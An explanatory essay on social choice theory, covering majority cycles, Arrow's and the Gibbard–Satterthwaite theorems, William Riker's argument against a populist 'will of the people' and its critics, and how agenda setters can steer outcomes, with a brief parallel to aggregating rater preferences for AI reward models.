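# Incoherent majority will and the power of whoever sets the agenda

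## Majority preference, voting cycles and agendas

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into one collective decision. It goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda over the right way to count votes, and it took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 on the limits of procedures for combining preferences. Much of the field grew out of the fact that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most members of a group prefer one option to a second, most prefer the second to a third, and most prefer the third to the first.

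The American political scientist William Riker (1920–1993) made that fact the centre of a well-known argument that elections do not reveal a will of the people. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, credit him with bringing game theory and social choice theory into political science. He chaired the political science department at the University of Rochester from 1962 to 1977 and built it around what he named "positive political theory", the study of politics through formal models that can be tested against evidence. In the 1950s he wrote a paper on whether Arrow's result applied to actual voting practices. He made the full argument in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), which relies on a few definitions and two theorems, one by Arrow and one by the economist Duncan Black.

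### A cycle among three voters

A preference profile lists how every voter ranks the options. Each voter's ranking must be consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The profile determines the majority relation, in which one option beats another if more voters rank it higher. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

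It can also have none. Take three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 ranks A first, B second, C third.
- Voter 2 ranks B first, C second, A third.
- Voter 3 ranks C first, A second, B third.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members would have preferred the same one of the other two. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter has a clear ranking of the options. Riker used the same example with the letters X, Y and Z, in a table that Pierre Lemieux reprints in his review of the book for the Cato Institute.

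An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a preference profile into a collective choice or a collective ranking. Voting pair by pair is one such rule. In practice, a group that uses it also needs an agenda, which is a decision about which options come to a vote, in what pairs and in what order. The agenda setter is the person or body that makes this decision. A committee chair can set an agenda by putting A against B first and then the winner against C, or by never letting C come to a vote. The order of pairwise votes changes the result only if the majorities cycle, at least when everyone votes for the option they prefer in each pair, but the choice of which options to include can matter even without a cycle.

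### Three answers from one set of ballots

Under plurality rule, which most national elections use in some form, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. The rule takes no account of what voters think of the other options.

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With four options, a first place earns three points and a last place none. An option's Borda score is its total points divided by the number of comparisons it takes part in, or the share of those comparisons that it wins.

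*Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how far these rules can diverge. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates: three rank them A, B, C, D; five A, C, B, D; seven B, D, C, A; and six C, B, D, A.

| Candidate | First places | Head-to-head votes | Borda points | Borda points if D withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | loses to B, C and D | 24 | 16 |
| B | 7 | beats A and D, loses to C by 10 to 11 | 44 | 23 |
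| C | 6 | beats A, B and D | 38 | 24 |
| D | 0 | beats A, loses to B and C | 20 | – |

Plurality elects A, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last and A would lose to any of the others head-to-head. The Borda count elects B, with 44 of a possible 63 points. C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that C beats each of the others head-to-head. Specialists still disagree about whether B or C has the better claim. Condorcet's supporters count how many head-to-head contests a candidate wins, while Borda's supporters also consider the margins, so they give B's 21–0 victory over D more weight than its narrow loss to C.

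If D drops out and no voter changes their ranking, B loses the 21 points it took from D, C loses only 14, and C overtakes B to win the Borda count by 24 to 23. This happens even though D had no first places and every voter preferred B to D. The majority order in this profile is C, B, D, A, with no cycle, so whoever decides whether D stands can decide the winner under Borda's rule even when majority preferences are coherent.

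### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda each argued for a particular rule. Arrow instead listed properties that one might want a rule to have and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lays out the now-standard form, which has five properties.

- The rule has to work whatever rankings the voters happen to hold (unrestricted domain).
- It has to produce a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
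- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking has to agree (weak Pareto).
- There may be no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
- The collective ranking of any two options may depend only on how voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second, as the three-voter cycle shows, and the Borda count fails only the last.

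Independence is the hardest of the five to grasp, but another small example from the same entry helps. Three voters rank four options. The first ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. The example gives four points for first place and one for last, which adds the same amount to every total and changes no result. B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins with 10. The first voter still prefers A to B, and the other two still prefer B to A. The result flipped because one voter changed where B stands against C and D, and that voter might well have done so on purpose to help A. Borda is supposed to have answered critics who raised this problem by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

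Strictly, the independence condition concerns changes in voters' rankings of a fixed list of options, whereas withdrawing D in the earlier example changes the list. Arrow blurred this difference by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close. Under the Borda count, either kind of change can affect how two options compare, because each option also earns points against third options.

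How much does the theorem show? It shows that no rule can guarantee all five properties for every profile that might arise. It does not show that majorities cycle in any actual electorate, or that they do so often. A single troublesome profile is enough to disqualify a rule. When three voters rank three options without ties there are 216 possible profiles, and only 12 of them produce a cycle, yet those 12 are all it takes for majority voting to fail the second condition. (Nor does 12 in 216 say anything about real voters, whose rankings do not come out of a hat.)

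The theorem also depends on all five conditions. Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, describe what becomes possible when one is dropped. Without non-dictatorship, a group can let one person with consistent preferences decide everything. Without weak Pareto, it can adopt a fixed ranking regardless of how people vote. Nobody wants either result. Dropping independence allows the Borda count, and dropping unrestricted domain allows majority voting. Both of these options have serious defenders.

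Whether to insist on independence is more contested. The political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition, arguing that rules without it invite gross manipulation, as the ballot with B at the bottom illustrates. Gerry Mackie, one of Riker's main critics, objects that "irrelevant" is a loaded word. In the American presidential election of 2000, the condition would make the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and was relevant in any ordinary sense. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, also calls the condition unjustifiably strong, and argues that the impossibility disappears if it is modified and some further conditions are added. The disagreement seems to depend on what a voter's ranking of third options tells us. If it is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers A to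 B, a rule that ignores it loses useful information, but if it mostly reflects a voter's tactics or somebody's choice of which other options to list, a rule that uses it gives those people undue power.

The economist James Buchanan criticised the demand for a collective ranking in 1954, objecting that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to a group. Arrow later replied that a ranking without cycles makes the group's final choice independent of the path taken to reach it. A group with a powerful agenda setter would want that protection. Relaxing the demand slightly helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if collective ties may be inconsistent but Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only rules left give each member of some fixed group a veto.

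Arrow's theorem assumes that voters only rank the options. If they instead grade each option ("good", "acceptable", "poor") and the group ranks options by median grade, the method can satisfy all five conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If people's thresholds for "good" may differ widely, a similar impossibility result holds.

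### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948, Black found that a common kind of disagreement, in which voters have single-peaked preferences, cannot produce a cycle. Preferences are single-peaked when one can arrange the options along a line so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Tax rates are a natural example, as are candidates whom voters judge only by how left-wing or right-wing they are.

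The encyclopedia's example is the three bears, who have to agree on one temperature for their porridge. Papa prefers hot, then warm, then cold. Mama prefers cold, then warm, then hot. Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Their rankings differ, but they agree that the question is about temperature. Warm beats both hot and cold, and hot beats cold, each by two to one, so the majority relation is a proper ranking with warm at the top.

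Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles because, among any three options on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last. Moving from the middle in at least one direction takes the voter further from their favourite. If the three options formed a cycle, the middle one would lose to one of the outer ones, say the left. Every voter in that majority ranks left above middle, and since none of them ranks middle last, they all rank right last. The same majority therefore prefers left to right, so left beats both of the others and there is no cycle. In the three-voter example at the start, by contrast, each option is somebody's last choice. Whichever option goes in the middle, one voter's preferences are not single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) confirms in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

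Black's result also identifies the winner. When an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourite points, the median voter has as many others on one side as on the other. Against any option to the right of the median voter's favourite, that voter and everyone to the left form a majority for the favourite. Against any option to its left, the median voter and everyone to the right do the same. The median voter's favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner, so Baby bear is decisive in the porridge case. With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. For example, two voters with the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A.

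Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. For example, if voters care separately about taxes and foreign policy, three voters whose ideal positions form a triangle can produce the same cycle by ranking three candidates by closeness. Caplin and Nalebuff show that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, no rival can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. This limits instability only in groups that require such a large majority for change. The risk of cycles therefore depends a good deal on how nearly one-dimensional people's disagreements are, and there is some evidence that deliberation can bring preferences closer to a single line. Black hoped to build a general theory of politics on his result, but according to Aldrich,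 in *Duncan Black*, he never completed it, and it was Riker who went on to offer a theory of institutional politics.

### Why the argument reaches beyond elections

These results apply beyond citizens voting for candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists courts, expert panels and committees among the groups that the field covers. Criteria can also take the place of voters. The mathematician Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that a person who prefers whichever of two options wins on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for the same reason that a committee can.

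Developers who train AI systems on human judgments face a similar problem when they combine raters' preferences. They pay raters to compare two responses from a system and mark the better one, then fit a reward model that gives every response a single numerical score. Because the scores rank the responses, they must contradict at least one majority whenever most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers also decide which responses the raters see and how often, much as a chair decides what comes to a vote.

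The parallel has limits. A rater normally compares a few pairs and never ranks all the responses, so nobody has a full preference profile. Some comparisons also have a right answer, as when one response gets a date wrong. Condorcet showed that if each person is more likely than not to judge such a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Adding raters will therefore help settle disagreement about a date, which is mostly error. But it does not prevent a cycle when raters disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or gentle, since that disagreement may not be error.

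## Riker's argument against the will of the people

*Liberalism Against Populism* attacks one view of what voting is for, which Riker called populism. He used the word for the ideal that "what the people, as a corporate entity, want ought to be social policy" (quoted in Econlib's *What Is Populism*), not for a politics that sets ordinary people against an elite, as many people now use it. The Cato Institute review notes that Riker's populist also believes people are free when their wishes are law. On this view, an election matters because it reveals what the people want, and a government that carries out the result makes them free.

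Liberalism in Riker's sense claims far less than populism. "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more", he wrote (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*). A liberal of this sort can regard an election result as worthless evidence of what people want and still value the election, because it lets voters dismiss those who govern them. The two views do not call for different ballots or ways of counting. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, stresses that they are rival interpretations of the same elections.

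### Premises and conclusions

Riker spread his argument over a whole book of theorems and historical cases. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, condenses it into a few steps. In a similar form, and with Riker's conclusions, the argument is this:

1. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preference profile.
2. Majority preferences can form a cycle.
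3. Voters can vote strategically, and leaders can control the agenda.
4. Observers see votes and not the preferences behind them, so they cannot tell a manipulated outcome from any other.
5. Therefore the outcome of a vote has no fixed meaning as the will of the people.
6. Populism needs votes to reveal such a will, so populism fails.
7. Liberalism needs only that voters can remove officials, so liberalism survives.

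Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, reads Riker as claiming that every voting rule has at least one of three defects, though not necessarily all of them. The winner may be no better than some option the rule rejects, voters may gain by hiding their opinions, or the result may depend on the order in which options come up. The Borda count, for example, never produces a cycle, but voters can easily exploit it. A populist who changes rules to escape one defect therefore runs into another.

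Riker needed to show both that voting rules disagree and that results can be manipulated, because he had more than one opponent. He began with Rousseau's general will, an objectively correct common interest that citizens discover by voting on what is good for everyone. According to Dowding, he then largely set that idea aside and argued against people who think that votes add up preferences, whether selfish or about the good of society. Ambitious populists think there is one correct way to add up preferences, and Riker replied that there are several, with different results. More modest populists accept this, choose one good rule, and call its result the will of the people. Riker replied that manipulation is possible even under an agreed rule, so nobody can know that the result is the one sincere votes would have produced.

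### Nine voters and three winners

Riker's premise that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes is the easiest to check. Suppose nine voters choose among three options. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Head-to-head majorities | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |
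| Borda count | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |

The voters' rankings are the same in every row. Under plurality, A wins with four first places. A runoff eliminates B, whose two supporters move to C, and C wins. B has the fewest first places but beats each rival head-to-head. It also has the highest Borda total, because no voter ranks it last.

This profile contains no cycle. B beats both C and A, and C beats A, so the majority order is B, C, A. The preferences are also single-peaked, with B in the middle. The example therefore shows that voting rules can disagree without relying on the premise about cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard notes more generally that rules can diverge even when a Condorcet winner exists. Someone who refuted Riker on cycles would still have to answer this part of his argument.

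Two quite different methods agree on B here, which makes it look like the best choice. But the same methods chose different winners in the earlier example of twenty-one voters, and Riker thought there was no neutral way to settle which was right. He wrote that even Zeus, an imagined observer who knows every voter's true tastes, could not predict the group's choice without also knowing the method of aggregation.

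Riker also cited a real case. Teams of scientists had ranked possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner Jupiter/Saturn mission, and two analysts reported the rankings in 1976. Of four methods applied to those rankings, two picked one set of trajectories and two picked another, while plurality voting would have picked a third. The scientists knew their subject and presumably ranked the trajectories honestly. Still, the case shows only that voting rules can disagree in practice. Mackie maintains that the common rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real voters' preferences. If so, Riker is right that different rules can produce different results from the same preferences, but this makes little difference in most elections.

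### Cycles that somebody contrives

Scholars disagree about how common Riker thought cycles were. Kurrild-Klitgaard reads him as holding that they are almost universal but hard to see. Mackie (2003), in *Strategic voting and agenda control*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, cites pages where Riker grants that cycles nobody has contrived are "quite rare", because debate and shared ways of seeing an issue usually produce a Condorcet winner. The two readings are compatible if politicians had brought about most of the cycles that worried Riker.

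Mackie gives an example of how that could work. Suppose 60 per cent of a group prefer A to B. The 40 per cent who prefer B introduce a new option, C, which splits the majority, so that 70 per cent prefer B to C and 70 per cent prefer C to A. The minority first proposes C against A, and C wins. Then it proposes B against C, and B wins. B has won although 60 per cent prefer A to it and everyone voted sincerely. Mackie adds that this works only if something stops the majority from putting A against B again.

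In his later work Riker used the word "heresthetics" for the art of winning by changing the situation in which people choose. Kurrild-Klitgaard lists three forms of it: control over procedure, strategic voting, and the introduction of new issues that break up an existing majority. Riker's most famous and most disputed example of a new issue is slavery in American politics before 1860. His account of control over procedure relied on theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield about how far a series of majority votes can move the outcome once majorities cycle. His account of strategic voting relied on a different theorem, which does not involve cycles.

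### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A sincere vote goes to the option the voter prefers in the pair or list at hand. A strategic vote departs from this to get a better final result. Suppose the nine voters decide by pairwise votes, with A against B first and the winner against C. If everyone votes sincerely, B beats A by 5 to 4 and then beats C by 6 to 3. But if one of the three voters who rank C first and A last votes for A in the opening round, A wins that round by 5 to 4. C then beats A by 5 to 4, which gives that voter their first choice. If one of A's four supporters had foreseen this and voted for B, B would still have won. Nurmi gives a three-voter version of the same manoeuvre to show that strategic voting does not depend on a cycle.

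Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost every voting rule is open to strategic voting. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner for every possible combination of voters' rankings and under which at least three options can win. Every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or manipulable, meaning that for at least one combination of rankings some voter gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

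The proof can use Arrow's theorem. In outline, suppose that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under some rule. One can compare A with B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one the rule elects. Doing this for every pair gives a collective ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, and so does the rule.

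Riker inferred that people can manipulate any voting method in real use, and he thought it likely that they often do. The theorem supports only the inference about what is possible. It also has exceptions:

- Nobody can profit from a false ballot if the group draws one ballot at random and follows it, which is one reason why the theorem speaks of rules that leave nothing to chance.
- The rule has to accept every possible ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, a group can ask each voter for their favourite point and choose the median. With the nine voters that is B. A supporter of A who claims to favour C can only push the median further from A.

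Nurmi's more practical reservation is that a rule counts as manipulable if one voter could gain in a single profile, and that voter may need to know how everyone else will vote. A rule can therefore be manipulable without ever giving anyone a usable opportunity. But Nurmi warns that some rules require less information than others, and that under the Borda count a voter need only know which option is the strongest rival to their favourite. Nurmi also notes that the theorem does not strictly cover most rules in practical use, because they allow ties, but argues that all the otherwise plausible ones are manipulable anyway.

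### Votes and the preferences behind them

Riker's fourth premise is that observers cannot tell when people vote strategically, so they cannot correct for it. They see only the votes, which he called revealed tastes, and not the true tastes behind them.

Suppose the nine voters hold a plurality election, and the two who favour B vote for C to stop A. C wins by 5 to 4. The returns would be the same if five voters ranked C first, so no one could tell from the returns alone whether the two had voted strategically. A runoff that C won by 5 to 4 would leave the same doubt about how many voters ranked C first.

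Riker concluded that every voting outcome is meaningless, even when the vote is honest. Manipulated outcomes are meaningless because somebody manipulated them, he wrote, and "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". Mackie, in *All Men Are Liars*, considers this the basic pattern of Riker's whole argument. The reasoning depends on observers having only the votes to go on, but observers also have speeches, surveys, and how the same people voted on similar questions.

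### Arbitrary, uninterpretable, without authority

Riker moved freely between calling outcomes arbitrary, calling them uninterpretable, and denying that they morally oblige anyone. These claims rest on different premises, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

Riker calls an outcome arbitrary when it depends on the choice of rule or agenda as well as on what people want. Dowding points out that this does not mean random or unpredictable, since anyone who knows the rule and the rankings can work out the winner. The claim requires that rules disagree or majorities cycle, together with a judgment that no rule is better justified than its rivals. It does not require strategic voting or hidden preferences. Even Zeus, knowing everything about the nine voters, would find the outcome of their election arbitrary. But the claim applies only to profiles in which serious rules disagree or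 majorities cycle, and an option that wins under every serious rule has not won arbitrarily.

An outcome is uninterpretable if nobody can work back from it to the voters' preferences. Riker's claim that outcomes are uninterpretable depends on manipulation that observers cannot detect. It does not depend on cycles or on disagreement between rules, since insincere ballots could mislead even if everyone accepted the Borda count as the one correct rule. Dowding reports that Mackie finds a tension in the claim. An agenda setter has to know a good deal about what people want to manipulate them, so if manipulation is common, preferences cannot be so hard to discover. One reply is that this knowledge may be private, as when a party leader knows how members will vote and the public does not. Dowding stresses that unequal information is important to successful manipulation. This reply saves Riker from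 contradiction, but it limits his claim to what outsiders know at a particular time.

The claim about authority needs a different sort of premise, that people ought to obey the result of a vote because it expresses the popular will. If voting reveals no such will, there is nothing to obey. Riker wrote that a people who speak "in meaningless tongues" cannot make the law that sets them free, and that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) compares this argument with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's earlier attack on the popular will, which rested on how confused and changeable individual opinions are. Riker's argument would hold even if every citizen had complete and rational opinions.

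People can have reasons to accept the result of a vote even if it doesn't express the will of the people. Someone who thinks laws bind because all citizens had an equal say in making them can agree that outcomes are sometimes arbitrary and still think the laws bind. So Riker's conclusion about authority is a problem for populists, as he defines them, but mostly not for other defenders of majority rule.

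### What elections are still good for

Riker saw a point in voting because he thought it gave citizens a veto, which he described as "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse". The political scientist John Mueller endorses this phrase in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021). The veto might still prevent tyranny and make officials responsive. Dowding explains that Riker saw two dangers to citizens' liberty, oppression and inefficiency, and that officials who know voters may remove them have a reason to avoid both. This is true even if the officials don't represent a majority's view of anything. The Cato Institute review likens Riker's position to Friedrich Hayek's view that democracy is valuable as a precaution against the abuse of power.

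The defects Riker finds in voting also affect votes to remove officials, which is a problem for his liberalism. Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that if Riker were right about voting, his liberalism would amount to removing officials at random, and that its defence implicitly relies on the public good he had rejected. Dowding answers that arbitrary outcomes are not random. Good officials may sometimes lose and bad ones survive, but the threat of removal works as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones.

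Dowding's answer seems right as far as it goes, but Riker cannot accept it and still hold that outcomes are entirely uninterpretable. If bad officials are more likely to lose, then results carry some information about what voters think of them. The veto also depends on the voting rule. In the nine-voter example, let A be the incumbent. Five of the nine rank A last, yet plurality keeps A in office, while a runoff or the Borda count would remove A. A liberal who wants elections to deter bad officials therefore has to care about voting rules nearly as much as a populist does.

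Because Riker expected so little of elections, he wanted other protections against populist excess. The main one, he wrote in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reprints, is to keep the constitutional limits on government inherited from eighteenth-century Whigs. He also hoped that citizens would come to understand the results of social choice theory, though he expected that to take generations. Dowding objects that Riker's last chapter, which praises the institutions of the United States Constitution, goes well beyond his arguments. Riker's premises about voting do not show which limits are best. Judges who enforce such limits also decide by voting, so in principle the same problems can arise among them, although constitutionalists hope that precedent will keep judges' disagreements along a single dimension.

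### Caplan's objection and a charitable reading

The economist Bryan Caplan accuses Riker of treating a hypothetical possibility as a fact. In Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, he reconstructs Riker's argument as follows. Someone might have manipulated the votes behind any existing policy, so nobody can know whether a given policy resulted from manipulation, and it is therefore meaningless to call any policy popular. Caplan calls this the mathematician's fallacy. A mathematician either has a proof or has nothing, but most of what people know about the world is uncertain and still worth knowing. His example is Social Security, the American pension programme, which he would like to be unpopular, though his best guess is that it is extremely popular.

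Mackie objects to the same step on logical grounds, with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Any one of the banknotes in a pocket may have the highest serial number, but they cannot all have it. Similarly, any one vote may be the product of undetected manipulation, but it does not follow that all of them are. Mackie adds that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that all conversation is meaningless because people sometimes lie.

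Riker's wording is somewhat more careful than Caplan's summary. He called it "possible, even probable" that strategic vote-trading is commonplace, and made his conclusion conditional on that. Elsewhere he asserted that manipulation is "frequent but unidentified". He supported his claim about frequency with historical cases, which Mackie disputes one by one. But even if the claim is right, manipulation would make every outcome meaningless only if it were total. If one outcome in twenty is the product of manipulation and nobody knows which, each outcome has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. If the figure is one in three, there is much more reason for doubt, but a result is still evidence. How far to discount outcomes is an empirical question.

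Dowding accepts that Riker sometimes reasons this way but denies that Riker's main claim depends on it. As Dowding reads him, Riker takes the popular will to be people's sincere preferences over all the possibilities open to a society, and no ballot offers all of those. Voters choose among the few candidates who had the money, party backing or desire to stand, and they consider who can win. A vote therefore reveals what someone prefers given those constraints, just as buying beer rather than champagne reveals a preference given a budget. Dowding admits that winning the argument this way may gain Riker little, particularly if his followers want to use it to praise markets over democracy. The claim that votes reveal only constrained preferences is much weaker than the claim that outcomes are meaningless, and it is hard to deny.

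Under the weaker claim, better evidence would still help with some questions. In Caplan's examples, a large majority seems to lean one way, and a good survey can settle whether a policy is popular regardless of what happened in the legislature. A survey of the nine voters would likewise show that five of them rank A last, which a plurality count does not record. But it would not settle who ought to win, because the same nine rankings elect C in a runoff and B under the Borda count, and someone would still have to choose between the two methods.

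## How the order of votes decides the outcome when majorities cycle

If majorities don't cycle and people vote sincerely, an agenda setter gains nothing from choosing the order of pairwise votes, though she may still gain from choosing the options. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, calls the order an agenda's structure and the list of options its content.

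When majorities cycle, the order of votes affects the outcome. Later work has both weakened and strengthened the case Riker built on the theorems of McKelvey and Schofield, depending largely on how far ahead voters look and whether the agenda setter can change her plans during the voting.

### Sincere and sophisticated voters

In the earlier three-voter cycle, voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. A chair puts two of the options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third.

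| Agenda | Sincere voters choose | Sophisticated voters choose |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| A against C, then the winner against B | B | A |

When voters are sincere, the option that enters last always wins. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. The other two orders work the same way, so the chair can make any option win by putting it last.

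Sophisticated voters work backwards from the final vote. Suppose again that A and B go first. Everyone can see that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer B. Voter 1 therefore votes for B over A, their favourite, because choosing A would lead to C, their last choice. B wins the first vote and then beats C, the option that the chair held back.

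The chair can still get any result when voters are sophisticated, but needs a different order. If voters are sincere, a chair who wants A should hold A back until the final vote. If they are sophisticated, the chair should first put A against C, the one option that beats it, and hold back B. If the chair holds A back instead, sophisticated voters choose C. Voters' foresight doesn't remove the chair's power when only three options form a cycle, but it can when there are more.

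### McKelvey's theorem

Three voters have to divide $100 by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. The division (33, 33, 34) loses to (50, 50, 0), because voters 1 and 2 gain. That in turn loses to (98, 1, 1), because voters 1 and 3 gain. Two votes have taken voter 1 from $33 to $98. Voters 2 and 3 would now vote to return to (33, 33, 34), which completes a cycle, so a chair who favours voter 1 will want to close the voting before they can. Every division can be beaten, because whenever someone has a positive share, the other two can take it and split it between them.

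McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved something similar for policies represented as points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the levels of taxation and defence spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies that are closer to it. If no Condorcet winner exists, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. A setter who faces sincere voters and can hold as many votes as she likes can therefore get any policy.

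When three voters' ideal points form a triangle, an agenda setter can reach the policy she wants through a series of majority votes. Draw a circle around each ideal point that passes through the current policy. Each voter prefers any policy inside their own circle to the current one, so any point inside two of the circles beats the current policy by majority vote. Two circles fail to overlap only if the current policy lies on the straight line between their centres, and no policy lies on all three sides of a triangle at once. Some policy therefore always beats the current one, and some of the winning policies lie further from the triangle. The setter puts one of these to a vote, it wins, and new circles can be drawn through it. She repeats this until she is far enough out that the policy she wants beats the current one.

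There is almost never a Condorcet winner in two or more dimensions. One exists only if the voters' ideal points balance around it, for example with one voter in the middle and the others in opposing pairs. If one of those voters' ideal points shifts slightly, the balance is usually lost and there is no longer a Condorcet winner.

In 1978 the economist Norman Schofield extended the result to voters who don't judge policies by distance, as long as their preferences are differentiable. He also gave conditions under which policy can move in tiny steps along a continuous path where each later point beats an earlier one. Jeffrey Banks later corrected mistakes in some of his proofs. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) showed that virtually all policies belong to a single cycle, assuming only that voters have continuous preferences and that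 no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

A setter can even reach policies that are worse for everybody than the starting point. In the money example, (98, 1, 1) loses to (0, 2, 2), which gives voters 2 and 3 an extra dollar each and throws away $96. All three voters were better off with the original (33, 33, 34).

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that these results are commonly summarized as "anything can happen". That is a fair description of what is possible, but it gives little information about how hard a given outcome is to bring about. One way to measure this difficulty uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is the "yolk". If its radius is zero, all the median lines cross at one point, which is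 a Condorcet winner. According to *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, a setter can manipulate outcomes more easily as the radius grows.

A single vote can move policy at most two radii further from the centre of the yolk, while the centre beats any policy at least two radii away. So if the radius is 1 and the setter wants a policy 20 units out, she needs at least ten votes to get there from the centre. Once she is two units out, anyone else with the right to make a proposal could return policy to the centre in one vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, conclude that plausible agendas will probably produce outcomes near the middle. McKelvey's setter needs a monopoly on proposals and voters who vote sincerely and are willing to sit through many votes.

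### Agendas that the setter fixes in advance

How much voters gain by looking ahead depends on the kind of agenda the setter can use. In 1977 Nicholas Miller characterised the policies that such "sophisticated" voters can end up with when they vote by majority at every fork of a tree whose paths each end in a policy. His result implies that a setter who can commit to a complete plan, including what she will propose after every possible vote, can get her favourite among all the policies that a chain of majority votes connects to the starting point. In McKelvey's setting that means almost any policy, so looking ahead would not protect the voters.

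Most of the literature assumes a less flexible procedure, the amendment procedure. It begins with a default, the policy that stands if nothing passes. Each proposal is put to a vote against the current default, the winner becomes the new default, and the winner of the last vote takes effect. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out what an agenda setter can achieve under this procedure if she has to fix the whole list of proposals before voting begins.

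Their answer is that the setter can get her favourite among the policies that the default does not cover. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. Ignoring ties, a policy is within her reach if it beats the default or beats something that beats the default. A policy connected to the default only by a longer chain of majority wins is out of her reach.

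An example with four policies, w, x, y and z, makes this concrete. The setter does not vote, and she ranks them w, x, y, z. The default is z, her least favourite. There are three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks z first, then w, x and y.
- Voter 2 ranks x first, then y, z and w.
- Voter 3 ranks y first, then z, w and x.

Policy y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x, each by two votes to one. Policy z beats x and w, and y beats w. If the voters vote sincerely, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. She ends up with her favourite policy, w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

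Now suppose that the voters are sophisticated and the setter must fix her list in advance. She cannot get w, her first choice, because z covers it. That is, z beats w, and y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z but not x. She can therefore get x, her second choice, by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it then beats y. If x fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x. Voter 1 would much rather keep z, but rejecting x would lead to y, voter 1's last choice.

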